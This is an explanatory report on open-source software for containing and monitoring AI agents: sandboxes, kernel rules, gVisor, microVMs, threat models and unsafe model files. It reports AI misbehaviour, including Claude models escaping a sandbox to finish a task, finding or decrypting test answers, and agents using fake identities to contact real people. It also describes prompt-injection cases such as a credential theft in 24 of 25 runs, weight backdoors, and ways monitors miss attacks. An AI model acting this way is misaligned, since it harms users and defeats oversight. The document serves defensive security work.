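# Open-source software for containing and monitoring AI models: what exists, what it protects against, and its limits

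## What it means to contain and to monitor a model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works in a loop until its task ends. People use agents to write and run code, fetch web pages and operate online accounts, so a model's output can delete a file or send one to a stranger. Containment software limits what an agent can reach or do. Monitoring software records what the agent does and judges it, during the run or afterwards. Much of this software is open source, and a good part of it relies on techniques that operating-system designers developed decades before language models existed.

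### The parts of a running agent

A stored language model is a file of numbers called weights. The weights determine what output the model produces for a given input, and developers set them by training the model on many examples, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains. To produce output, a program called a model server must load the weights and do the arithmetic. *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, a manual page for the open-source server vLLM, shows that a single command can load a model, after which other programs can send it messages and receive text over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

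A model cannot touch a user's files on its own. The harness is the ordinary program that turns it into an agent. It assembles the text for the server that runs the model, reads the reply, carries out any tool calls in it and sends back the results. Tools are operations the model can request, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, uses "harness" for the layer that provides these tools and manages the text the model receives.

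The host is the computer, including its operating system, that runs the tools' code. It is often a different machine from the one that holds the weights. For example, a developer's laptop may run the harness and the tools while the model server runs in a data centre. Some tools run elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Anthropic's servers run web searches and hosted code execution, and the customer's program usually receives only the finished results.

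### From a request to an action

Anthropic documents its agent loop with an example in which a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains login code, and the job takes four turns.

1. The harness sends the server the request, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model's reply contains a call to the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and adds the output, three failures, to the conversation.
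2. The model's next reply asks for two files, the login code and its tests. The harness returns their contents.
3. The model outputs an edit to auth.ts and a second `npm test`. The harness applies the edit and runs the command, and all three tests pass.
4. The last reply is plain text telling the developer that the bug is gone. A reply without a tool call ends the loop.

Here the model's server sent out only text in a fixed format, containing the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness parsed that text and started the command. The step just before the command starts is an obvious place for a check, and Anthropic's harness lets developers attach a function there that inspects each tool call and can reject it. If it does, the run continues. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach.

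The harness is also an obvious place to keep a record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the open-source harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the conversation so far with every call to the server, including earlier tool calls and their results. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain file on the developer's machine.

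Such a record is thorough, but it covers only text. It contains the command `npm test` and the printed output, but not what the tests did while they ran. The tests are programs, and they may load many packages written by people the developer doesn't know. Any of that code can open files or connect to the network without printing anything. Software that observes or limits these actions has to work at a lower level, in the operating system.

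### What happens on the host

When the harness runs `npm test`, the operating system starts a **process**, a running program with its own memory. The test runner and the harness are separate processes, and ordinarily neither can read the other's memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs run in sequence exchange results only through explicit channels, such as pipes and temporary files.

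The **kernel**, such as Linux, is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and the network, and a process must make a **system call** to use any of these. The test runner makes the `read` call to load auth.ts. Pirch and colleagues point out that almost any attempt to read stored data goes through this call, which is why a kernel can enforce a rule about files without any information about the program or its purpose. By default, the kernel gives the test runner the same rights as the developer who started the agent. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can run any command its user could.

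A **container** is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. Docker is the best-known tool for making them. The project folder can look like the entire disk from inside, but the processes still use the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran five sandbox products on one Linux machine and checked the kernel version inside each. In Daytona, which is built on containers, the version matched the host's exactly. They conclude that published kernel flaws which an ordinary program can trigger apply inside that container as they do on the host.

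A **virtual machine** is a computer imitated in software, with a kernel of its own. E2B, another of the five products, runs each sandbox as a small virtual machine, and there the version was Linux 6.1.158 while the host ran 6.8.0. Hostile code that takes over this inner kernel still has to get past the program that runs the virtual machine. (Other designs fall between the two, such as gVisor, which answers most system calls itself.)

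**Egress** is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A model needs egress to download a missing package for the tests, because a download begins with an outgoing request, but it could also use egress to send the login code to a stranger. An operator can restrict egress with an allowlist, for example one that permits only the package registry.

The **trusted computing base** is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. If a container is supposed to keep the test runner out of the developer's home folder, the set includes the host's kernel and the program that sets up the container. The test runner is not in the set, because the protection should hold even if the tests are malicious. Designers try to keep the set small so that there is less privileged code to audit. Any custom component the protection depends on is also in the set, however small. Anthropic's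 *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the virtual machines and gVisor proved dependable, but a network proxy the company had written itself failed.

### Containment, monitoring and training

Training changes what a model tends to do, monitoring observes and evaluates what it does, and containment limits what it can do. If the developer in the example keeps a file of cloud credentials in the home folder, training can make the model less likely to output a command that opens it. A monitor can log such a command and raise an alarm, or hold the command until someone approves it. Containment can leave the file out of the sandbox, so that the command fails regardless of why the model output it.

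A model's tendency to resist attacks can be strong and still fall well short of a guarantee. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Attacks succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past AI safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. The two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

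This report groups written instructions with training, even when they look like rules. Codex opens each conversation with a message to the model stating which folders it may write to and whether it has network access. This message is separate from the sandbox, which is code. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so outside tools that a user connects must supply their own protection. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and related agents keep security guidance in text files that only the model interprets, so later text in the conversation can override it.

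The line between monitoring and containment is less clear, because a monitor that can block a command also limits what happens. A file boundary applies the same rule every time, while a monitor has to judge whether a command is dangerous, and some dangerous commands look ordinary. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that read like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, through egress controls and a boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

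That case favours containment, but others favour monitoring. An agent repairing auth.ts needs permission to edit the file, and the same permission lets it delete the file or write login code that passes the tests but admits the wrong people. No boundary can allow the good edit and block the bad one, so a person or a program has to check the edit. Containment can also make monitoring harder. When Anthropic put its desktop agent Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, the security software that companies run on their employees' computers could no longer inspect what the agent was doing. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

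"Sandbox" usually means an environment that gives code access only to chosen files, network destinations and system functions, but the word is also used for a simulated environment, which causes confusion. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace this second meaning to ToolEmu, a research system in which GPT-4 makes up each tool's output from a description of the tool. If an agent ran `npm test` in such an environment, no process would start. A second model would write a plausible list of test failures, and the agent would continue from there. Researchers can use this to learn what an agent would attempt without building the real tools, but the simulation isolates nothing, so it would offer no protection if the same agent were given a real shell.

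### What "open source" covers

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, run, change and pass on. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces the idea to the free software movement of the 1980s and the term to the late 1990s. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, lists the same freedoms to use, study, modify and share AI systems.

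An open-weight model meets only part of this. Its developer publishes the weights, so others can download, run and adapt the model, but usually keeps back the training data and the code that produced it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that calling such models "open source" often overstates how transparent they are. A more basic difference for containment is that a reviewer can work out from a sandbox's source code which files and destinations it permits, but nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what the model will do. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts language models with the Linux kernel, which people wrote and other people can read.

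A model's weights and the software around it can each be open or closed. Codex, for example, has an open-source harness but by default calls OpenAI models that run on the company's servers. When the weights are public, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, which NTIA notes limits the developer's ability to monitor use. Whoever runs the model then has to provide any containment and monitoring.

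Customers of a hosted service may be unable to check which code it runs, even if it is built on open components. On its page *Built in the open*, E2B invites security teams to review the exact code that enforces the boundary, which is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. E2B offers that runtime as a managed cloud service or for customers to install themselves. Customers who install it know which code is running, while cloud customers have to take the company's word for it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could establish the isolation engine's default version in the self-hosted edition but recorded "opaque" for the cloud edition.

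Open-source software can also become closed. Daytona (2026) announced on 11 June that it was closing its source, saying that public code helps attackers study the product. The old repository is still online for anyone to use or copy, but the company no longer updates it, so others will have to make any fixes to that version.

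## Threat models: what the tools are meant to stop

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want and which parts of the system the defender is willing to trust. A reviewer can work out what a sandbox permits from its source code, but needs a threat model to judge whether that is strict enough. Users of agent sandboxes often have to guess the threat model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Willison makes an exception for Anthropic's account of its own products, which starts from three sources of risk.

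### Three sources of risk

Anthropic divides the threats into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. In user misuse, a user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Examples include asking the agent to get around an annoying check, or running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, either by prompt injection or by attacking the software that runs the agent.

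EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that came to light in mid-2025, clearly falls under attacks by outsiders. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes how an email with crafted instructions could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, is much harder to classify.

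The researcher played an external attacker, emailing the employee a prompt ready to paste with a request along the lines of "can you run this for me?". The employee passed the prompt on without noticing what it did, and Anthropic's definition of user misuse includes carelessness. The model then carried out a theft that the employee did not want, though Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Standard terms for prompt injection don't settle the matter either. Chhabra and colleagues define an injection as direct when the end user is the attacker, and as indirect when the attacker supplies third-party content that the agent processes. Here the text arrived directly, but the user was a victim. (Anthropic calls it direct, going by the route the text took.)

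Anthropic's model-level defences failed because they rely on the user's intent. They compare what the agent is about to do with what the user requested. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent then tries to send a password file to a stranger, the two don't match and a classifier can raise an alarm. In the exercise, the agent's action matched the request, and the classifier had no access to the email behind the request or to the employee's mistaken belief about what the prompt did.

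The 24 successes came from one prompt against one product, so they don't measure how often phishing succeeds in general, but they do show that an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it reliably. Besides the file and egress controls that Anthropic recommends, a monitor with a rule that allows no exceptions, such as "never send credential files to an unlisted address", might also have caught the theft. But such a rule works because it applies no matter who made the request, which makes it very close to a boundary.

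Text that a user gives a model can also reach other agents later as third-party content, which is a different source of risk. After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a canary to the thread, a distinctive string that would show whether an agent had picked up the text. Later in 2026, after Claude models had reached live systems during security tests, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

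The three sources overlap, and a single incident can involve all of them. Separating them still helps in choosing monitors, because a monitor can detect an action nobody requested by comparing it with the request. That comparison doesn't help when the request itself is harmful. The distinction matters less for boundaries such as sandboxes, which apply regardless of who caused the action. The exception is a malicious user who owns the machine and can switch the sandbox off.

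### A laptop, a cloud service and a laboratory

On a developer's laptop, the assets are whatever the developer's account can open, such as source code, cloud credentials and logged-in services. The developer is trusted, and the danger comes from code and text that other people wrote, or from the model's own mistakes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists three sources of untrusted code on such machines: shell commands that a model generates, scripts that the agent fetches as it runs, and plugins of unknown origin. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious third-party "skills", which are plugins that describe to an agent how to do a task and can include their own programs.

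The laptop's owner normally trusts the harness too, but harnesses have had security flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the harness read a project's settings at startup, before asking "Do you trust this folder?", so a downloaded project could use those settings to run its author's commands. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing that step until the user has answered. The chip maker NVIDIA recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including startup scripts and plugins, and blocking reads outside the project folder. This leaves the owner with considerably less software to trust.

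Trusting a user's judgement is separate from trusting their motives. Claude Code's typical user can read a shell command and decide whether to allow it, but most users of Claude Cowork, which is meant for general office work, can't. Anthropic treats this as a different threat model, so it originally ran the whole Cowork agent in a virtual machine instead of relying on users to approve commands.

A cloud service with many customers has to treat each customer as a possible attacker, because anyone with an account can run hostile code. The provider mainly needs to protect its own machines and other customers' data, and damage inside the attacker's own sandbox hardly matters. The code execution feature of claude.ai is an example of such a service. No code runs on the user's computer, and each session gets a temporary file system in a gVisor container. Anthropic says its work before launch was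 mostly traditional security engineering, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

The provider must trust the isolation layer and the software that creates and assigns sandboxes, and a mistake in either can expose many customers at once. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study of a system that leaked data from one session to another because it did not isolate files.

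Evidence about one setting may therefore be of little use in another. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products, assuming an operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure they own and trust. The comparison leaves out attacks by one customer on another, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and side channels, in which a program infers another program's data from traces in the processor they share. A company that hosts strangers' code would need evidence on all three before relying on the results.

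In a laboratory that tests dangerous capabilities, the adversary is the model. To learn what it can do, testers may switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, and they may tell it to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs evaluations in which the agent's task is to escape its sandbox. In March 2026, AISI reported that advanced models can reliably escape through common configuration mistakes when prompted to.

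The test itself also needs protection. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out a threat model that covers both harm to the outside world and corruption of the evaluation setup and the evidence it produces. An agent that finds the answer key may harm nobody, but the laboratory can no longer rely on the agent's score. Claude has done this, identifying the benchmark it was taking and decrypting the answers.

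Information about the testers is another asset to protect. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on their own platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, all without breaking out of the sandbox.

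The main trusted part in a laboratory is the program that runs the agent loop, which the agent must not be able to reach. METR's *sandbox network isolation* describes this setup in Hawk, the platform METR uses to evaluate AI models. The trusted program makes all the calls to the model, using a short-lived token in place of the provider's key, and Hawk keeps these credentials out of the agent's environment. Test designers can also cut the network connection of a single service, such as one that holds a hidden test set. Individual tests are less trusted, and according to METR's *hardening high risk evals*, Hawk will not start a test that requests internet access when the settings for the whole batch allow none.

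A laboratory that allows internet access puts outsiders at risk, and a threat model that covers only escape leaves out this risk. In a test that AISI reported in August 2026, researchers had deliberately enabled network access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. CyberScoop reports that agents used fake identities to contact the maintainers of a real software project. AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI has since said it will review how it handles outside tests of its models, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions.

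### How AISI classifies isolation

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) introduces software for running agent tests and a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes.

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host or compromising it.
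- Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet.

Separating the axes lets a laboratory tighten one without tightening the others. For instance, a model whose only tool is a calculator poses little risk to the host, while a model with a shell but no network access needs strong host isolation even though it cannot send data out directly. AISI intends the person responsible for the test and the technical lead to make the choice together, case by case.

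A label such as T0.H2.N2 gives a level on each of AISI's axes, here zero for tooling and two for both host and network. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use this label in their comparison and explain it as a single-tenant operator, an actively hostile guest (the code inside the sandbox) and no network egress. The last two parts fit AISI's axes well, since H2 would then mean a host barrier meant to withstand code that is trying to break out, and N2 would mean a network with no outbound access. "Single-tenant" does not fit, because T stands for tooling, not for how many customers share a machine. T0 makes more sense if it means no limits on tools, which would suit a study whose sandboxes run arbitrary Python.

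Even when everyone reads the label the same way, it describes only the barriers and leaves out the assets and the trusted parts, so two organisations could use the same label while protecting quite different things.

It also leaves out authority, meaning what an agent may do with access it legitimately has. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent that had permission to use a gym's booking interface and cancelled someone else's reservation. The permission specified which interface the agent could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped this, and proposes authorization that ties each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition.

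### Model files that run code

Another threat arises before the agent starts running, when the model server loads a file of weights, often one published by a stranger. Some file formats let the file's author run code inside the server during loading. A sandbox around the agent's tools does not protect against this, because the server is outside it.

The best-known format with this problem is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function by name and call it with values from the file. They are meant for tasks such as rebuilding an array of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run a shell command with the rights of whoever opened the file. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, long relied on pickle for its weights files. Since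 version 2.6, from early 2025, its loader accepts only a restricted set of functions by default, though users can turn the restriction off.

Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, developed safetensors as a replacement. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to execute. A bug in the loader could still be exploitable, but that risk is much smaller than the risk from a format that runs code by design. The protection covers only the weights file. Some models also come with custom Python code, which the loading library will run if the user allows it.

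Many pickle files are still in circulation, and open-source scanners such as picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling check them. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, works out which functions the file would import, and can compare these with a list of dangerous functions. A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing on its list. An attacker may have used a harmful function missing from the list, or built an irregular file that the scanner and the real loader interpret differently. Fickling can also use an allowlist, which handles unfamiliar functions better but may reject harmless files.

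File scans cannot show how a model will behave. Singh and colleagues point to BadVLA, an attack on models that control robots, in which the altered model can keep performing well on ordinary tasks but deviate when a particular trigger appears. The harmful behavior is encoded in the model's weights, so the model could be stored in a valid safetensors file and pass every scan. The safest way to open an unknown file is on an isolated machine without credentials or network access, which limits what hidden code can do if a scanner has missed it. This does not remove a trigger hidden in the weights, and only the containment around the running agent limits that trigger's effects.

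### Threats and tools

In the table, "None" marks threats that no kind of containment or monitoring software reliably addresses, although some tools may limit the damage.

| Threat | Kind of tool that addresses it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code reads or deletes files outside the project | Sandbox that exposes only chosen folders | Damage inside those folders |
| Hostile code exploits a flaw in the host's kernel | gVisor or a virtual machine | Flaws in the isolating program itself |
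| One customer's code reaches another customer's data | gVisor or a virtual machine, with a fresh environment for each session | Side channels and flaws in the management software |
| Code sends data to a stranger | Egress allowlist | Theft through a permitted destination |
| A web page, file or tool result contains hidden instructions | Classifier that inspects content before the model reads it, plus limits on files and egress | Attacks that the classifier misses and the limits allow |
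| A user pastes in a harmful prompt by mistake | Limits on files and egress | Harm within those limits, which checks on user intent won't catch |
| A plugin or skill contains malicious code | Sandbox that encloses plugins as well as shell commands | Text in the plugin that steers the model |
| The agent finds the answers to a test or tampers with its score | Scorer, answers and logs outside the agent's reach | Clues about the test inside the sandbox |
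| A weights file runs code when the server loads it | safetensors, file scanners and loading on an isolated machine | Custom code that comes with the model |
| The agent changes the wrong person's records through an interface it may use | Authorization for each record; no sandbox helps | Harmful changes to the right person's records |
| The agent makes a harmful edit to a file that it has to edit | None | A human reviewer or a monitor may notice the edit |
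| The weights contain a hidden trigger | None | Containment limits what the triggered model can reach |
| A malicious user runs an open-weight model on their own machine | None | The user controls every safeguard on that machine |

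## Isolation: what separates the agent's code from the host

Suppose `npm test` loads a malicious package that tries to open `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`, a file of cloud keys in the developer's home folder. On an ordinary Linux machine, the package makes the system call `openat` with that path. The kernel follows the path folder by folder, checks whether the process's user may read the file, and if so returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses for later reads. The package runs with the developer's rights, so it gets the keys. The test runner opens `auth.ts` in the project folder the same way. A sandbox has to refuse the request for the keys but allow the one for `auth.ts`.

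Four kinds of boundary can do this: rules in the host's kernel, containers, user-space kernels and microVMs. They differ mainly in how much of the host's code the package can still attack after it fails to get the file.

### Rules in the host's kernel

Linux has several kinds of rule that handle the request differently. A mount **namespace** gives a process its own file tree. The small open-source launcher bubblewrap can start the tests in a tree with only the system libraries and the project folder. When the package tries to read the credentials, the kernel finds no file at that path.

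**Landlock** restricts which files a process can access without changing the file tree. Before the tests start, the launcher gives the kernel a list of folders that the process and its children may read or write. If the tests try to open the credentials, the kernel can locate them but denies access because no rule on the list covers them.

**seccomp** filters system calls by number and by simple numeric arguments. A path reaches the kernel as an address in the program's memory, and a seccomp filter can't read what is stored there. It can block `openat` altogether, but it can't allow the call for `auth.ts` and block it for the credentials, so people mostly use seccomp to switch off calls that a program doesn't need.

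On a Mac, Seatbelt does roughly the same job as Landlock, with the kernel checking requests against a policy. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) puts Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap in one class because the sandboxed program still uses the host's kernel.

That kernel makes the decision in all these cases, so every part of it that the package can still reach must be free of exploitable bugs. Whoever wrote the policy must also have listed the right folders. gVisor's developers warn that a program under such rules is "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a rival design to promote, but their reasoning is sound. A flaw in any system call that the package may still make could let it take over the kernel, and with it all the rules, including the one about the credentials.

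### Sandlock: fixed rules and a small supervisor

Sandlock, an open-source tool by Wang and Zheng, combines Landlock and seccomp to isolate agents on developers' machines. It needs no administrator rights or container image. The kernel enforces every rule that Sandlock can set before a command starts, and a small program called the supervisor handles decisions that can only be made while the command runs.

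To run `npm test`, Sandlock creates a child process and holds it until the supervisor is ready. The child applies the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter to itself before starting the tests. When the package tries to access the credentials, Landlock blocks it in the kernel without involving the supervisor.

Some decisions need information that exists only during the run, such as the network address a program is about to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor, which can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out itself. If the supervisor checks an address in the program's memory and then lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again, and another thread may have changed it since the check. To avoid this race, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. File paths have the same problem,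 so Sandlock leaves decisions about them to Landlock. Sandlock refuses any call it can't check without such a race.

Developers can also tighten the rules partway through a run. Installing packages requires network access but running the tests may not, so a developer can have Sandlock cut off the network when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on this mechanism to block commands by name, since hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. Sandlock can also redirect an agent's changes to a separate layer, which the user can inspect and then merge or discard.

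Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a machine with a six-core Ryzen 5 processor. The trivial command `echo` took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, which added about 5 of them, and roughly 44 times as long in Docker. The database Redis ran at full speed under Sandlock, within measurement noise, and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. Sandlock also followed its policy in all ten of their checks, which included an attempt to read outside the granted folders.

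Those checks used ordinary requests, so they show that Sandlock applies its policy correctly but give little evidence of how it would withstand an attack on the kernel or the supervisor. Sandlock's isolation depends on the kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that embeds Sandlock all being free of exploitable bugs. Wang and Zheng put kernel flaws outside their threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or later. It will not run on an older kernel, where it would otherwise enforce a weaker policy without telling the user.

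### Containers

A container combines namespaces and seccomp with control groups, a kernel feature that limits how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use. It usually starts from an image, a packaged file tree that includes the program's libraries. When the package tries to read the credentials, the kernel looks them up in the container's file tree. That tree holds the image and any folders the developer has mounted, so the credentials aren't found.

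The host's kernel made this decision, as it would under bubblewrap. The kernel must be free of exploitable bugs, and so must Docker and the lower-level program that assembles the container, because they set up the mounts and filters.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon's cloud division on its own microVM software, calls seccomp a container's most important security boundary. Seccomp restricts which system calls a program can make, and the paper explains why it is hard to make tight. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 to run without problems. Each call that an operator blocks removes some kernel code from attack, but may also break a program. The problem is worse for coding agents, which install, compile and run whatever a project needs, so their operators can't block very much.

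### A user-space kernel: gVisor

gVisor's central component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a memory-safe language. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places gVisor between containers and Firecracker on a spectrum, according to how much work each design moves out of the host's kernel.

When the package calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry looks for the path in its own file tree, finds no credentials there and returns an error. `auth.ts`, however, is in a folder on the host. To open such a file, the Sentry originally sent a request to the Gofer, a separate and more trusted process outside the sandbox, which opened it.

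In June 2023, gVisor (2023) made directfs, a faster way to access files, the default. The Gofer now gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each permitted folder, and the Sentry opens files in that folder with its own calls to the host's kernel. The Sentry can't see any other host files, climb out of a permitted folder, or follow a link that leads elsewhere. Avoiding the Gofer cut the running time of some realistic workloads by 12%. The developers acknowledge that gVisor now depends less on its system-call filters and more on Linux's own file isolation.

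Operators can turn directfs off for a stricter but slower sandbox, according to gVisor's *Filesystem* page. gVisor's *Security Model* includes the principle that the Sentry may not open new files on the host, but this is true only with directfs off.

To take over the host, the package would normally have to exploit the Sentry first and then the host's kernel, through the limited set of calls the Sentry may make. According to gVisor, the two share no code, so one bug is unlikely to compromise both. An attacker who controls only the Sentry can still access every folder the operator has shared with the sandbox. The Gofer and the mechanism that intercepts calls are also part of the trusted computing base. gVisor offers little protection against side channels in the processor and relies on the host and the hardware for that.

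### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine, like those that E2B runs, with its own kernel, which the host treats as untrusted. Firecracker, the open-source virtual machine monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, is a host program that runs a virtual machine and imitates its devices. When code inside a microVM requests a file, the request goes through several layers.

1. The package calls `openat`, and the kernel inside the virtual machine, the guest kernel, looks for the path on its virtual disk. The credentials aren't on that disk, so the request fails.
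2. If the test runner asks for `auth.ts`, which someone has copied onto the disk, the guest kernel checks permissions and opens it.
3. When the contents aren't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel asks Firecracker for numbered blocks of the disk.
4. Firecracker reads those blocks from a disk image, an ordinary file on the host. The host's kernel checks only whether Firecracker may read that image, and it never receives the name `auth.ts`.

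The guest kernel controls access inside the virtual machine, but the host's safety doesn't depend on it. Even if the package takes over the guest kernel, it controls only the contents of the virtual disk. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in Firecracker, in the processor's virtualisation features, or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that uses those features.

Agache and colleagues tried to keep Firecracker small for this reason. It had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose monitor it replaced. It imitates only a few devices, and the code for its virtual disk is around 1,400 lines. A wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker itself with namespaces and a filter that allowed 24 system calls at the time. Kernel rules, which form the whole boundary in Sandlock, are a second layer of defence here. Firecracker still relies on the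 host's kernel for scheduling, memory and disk access, which Agache and colleagues acknowledge makes the trusted computing base larger.

Firecracker offers no way to share a host folder, because file systems are large and complicated, and sharing one would expose more of the host's kernel to the guest. This restriction suits a cloud service, but a developer on a laptop usually wants the agent's edits to appear in the real project folder. Prasakis, who compared microVM sandboxes for Macs, notes that mounting host folders is common. Some component on the host must then open real files at the guest's request, so isolation also depends on that component being correct.

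Cloud Hypervisor, another program for running microVMs, is also written in Rust, and Agache and colleagues describe it as sharing much of its code with Firecracker. libkrun is a library that lets another program start a microVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no seccomp filter around libkrun in the sandbox product microsandbox, so a flaw in libkrun there would expose more of the host than a flaw in a jailed Firecracker.

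Kata Containers runs on top of a virtual machine monitor. It runs an ordinary container inside its own light virtual machine, so people can keep their container tools. How much code must be correct for the isolation to hold depends on the monitor. Agache and colleagues list Kata among the projects that built on QEMU.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that run inside another program, the runtime. It has no instruction for making a system call, so to open a file, a program calls a function that the runtime supplies, and the runtime can allow or refuse the request. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains that programs start with minimal privileges by default. Our package would therefore have no access to files unless someone had granted it.

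The runtime and the functions it supplies must be free of exploitable bugs. If a compiler turns the WebAssembly into machine code in advance, that compiler must work correctly and a trusted party must run it, as *TinyContainer* (2026) points out for small devices. Compatibility is the bigger obstacle for coding agents. Agache and colleagues rejected isolation by language runtime for Lambda because customers run arbitrary Linux programs there. An agent that runs `npm test` on an existing project has much the same problem.

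### What the boundaries cost

The figures below come from different machines and years, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Wang and Zheng benchmarked Sandlock and Docker but not bubblewrap or gVisor, for which they give approximate figures.

| Boundary | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 5 ms added | No measurable slowdown of Redis |
| bubblewrap | About 30 ms | No second kernel to run |
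| Docker container | About a quarter of a second | Redis at about 76% of full speed |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Slower system calls, plus memory for the Sentry |
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MB of memory overhead for each microVM |
| Kata Containers | Longer than Docker | A virtual machine for each container |

The entry for Kata comes from *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), and the Firecracker figures come from Agache and colleagues. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker and reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

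A Docker container takes longer to start than a virtual machine, and most of that time goes into preparing the image and the namespaces. gVisor's *Performance Guide* likewise attributes most of the start-up time in its Docker tests to Docker itself. bubblewrap also uses namespaces but skips the image, so it starts much faster.

Start-up time matters most when every command gets a fresh sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend about 8 seconds of that minute starting Docker containers, or a fifth of a second starting Sandlock. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids nearly all of this delay, but then a malicious package can leave files or processes behind for the next command.

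Cloud providers can hide the delay by starting microVMs in advance. Lambda does this because even 125 milliseconds is too slow when a customer's request is waiting. The average number of spare microVMs it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time it takes to create each microVM. At 8 requests a second and 0.125 seconds per microVM, it needs an average of one spare (8 × 0.125 = 1).

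Starting a bare sandbox accounts for only part of the wait. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times in agent sandboxes to loading libraries and data, and proposes starting from saved snapshots that already have them in memory. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both start-up time and total time.

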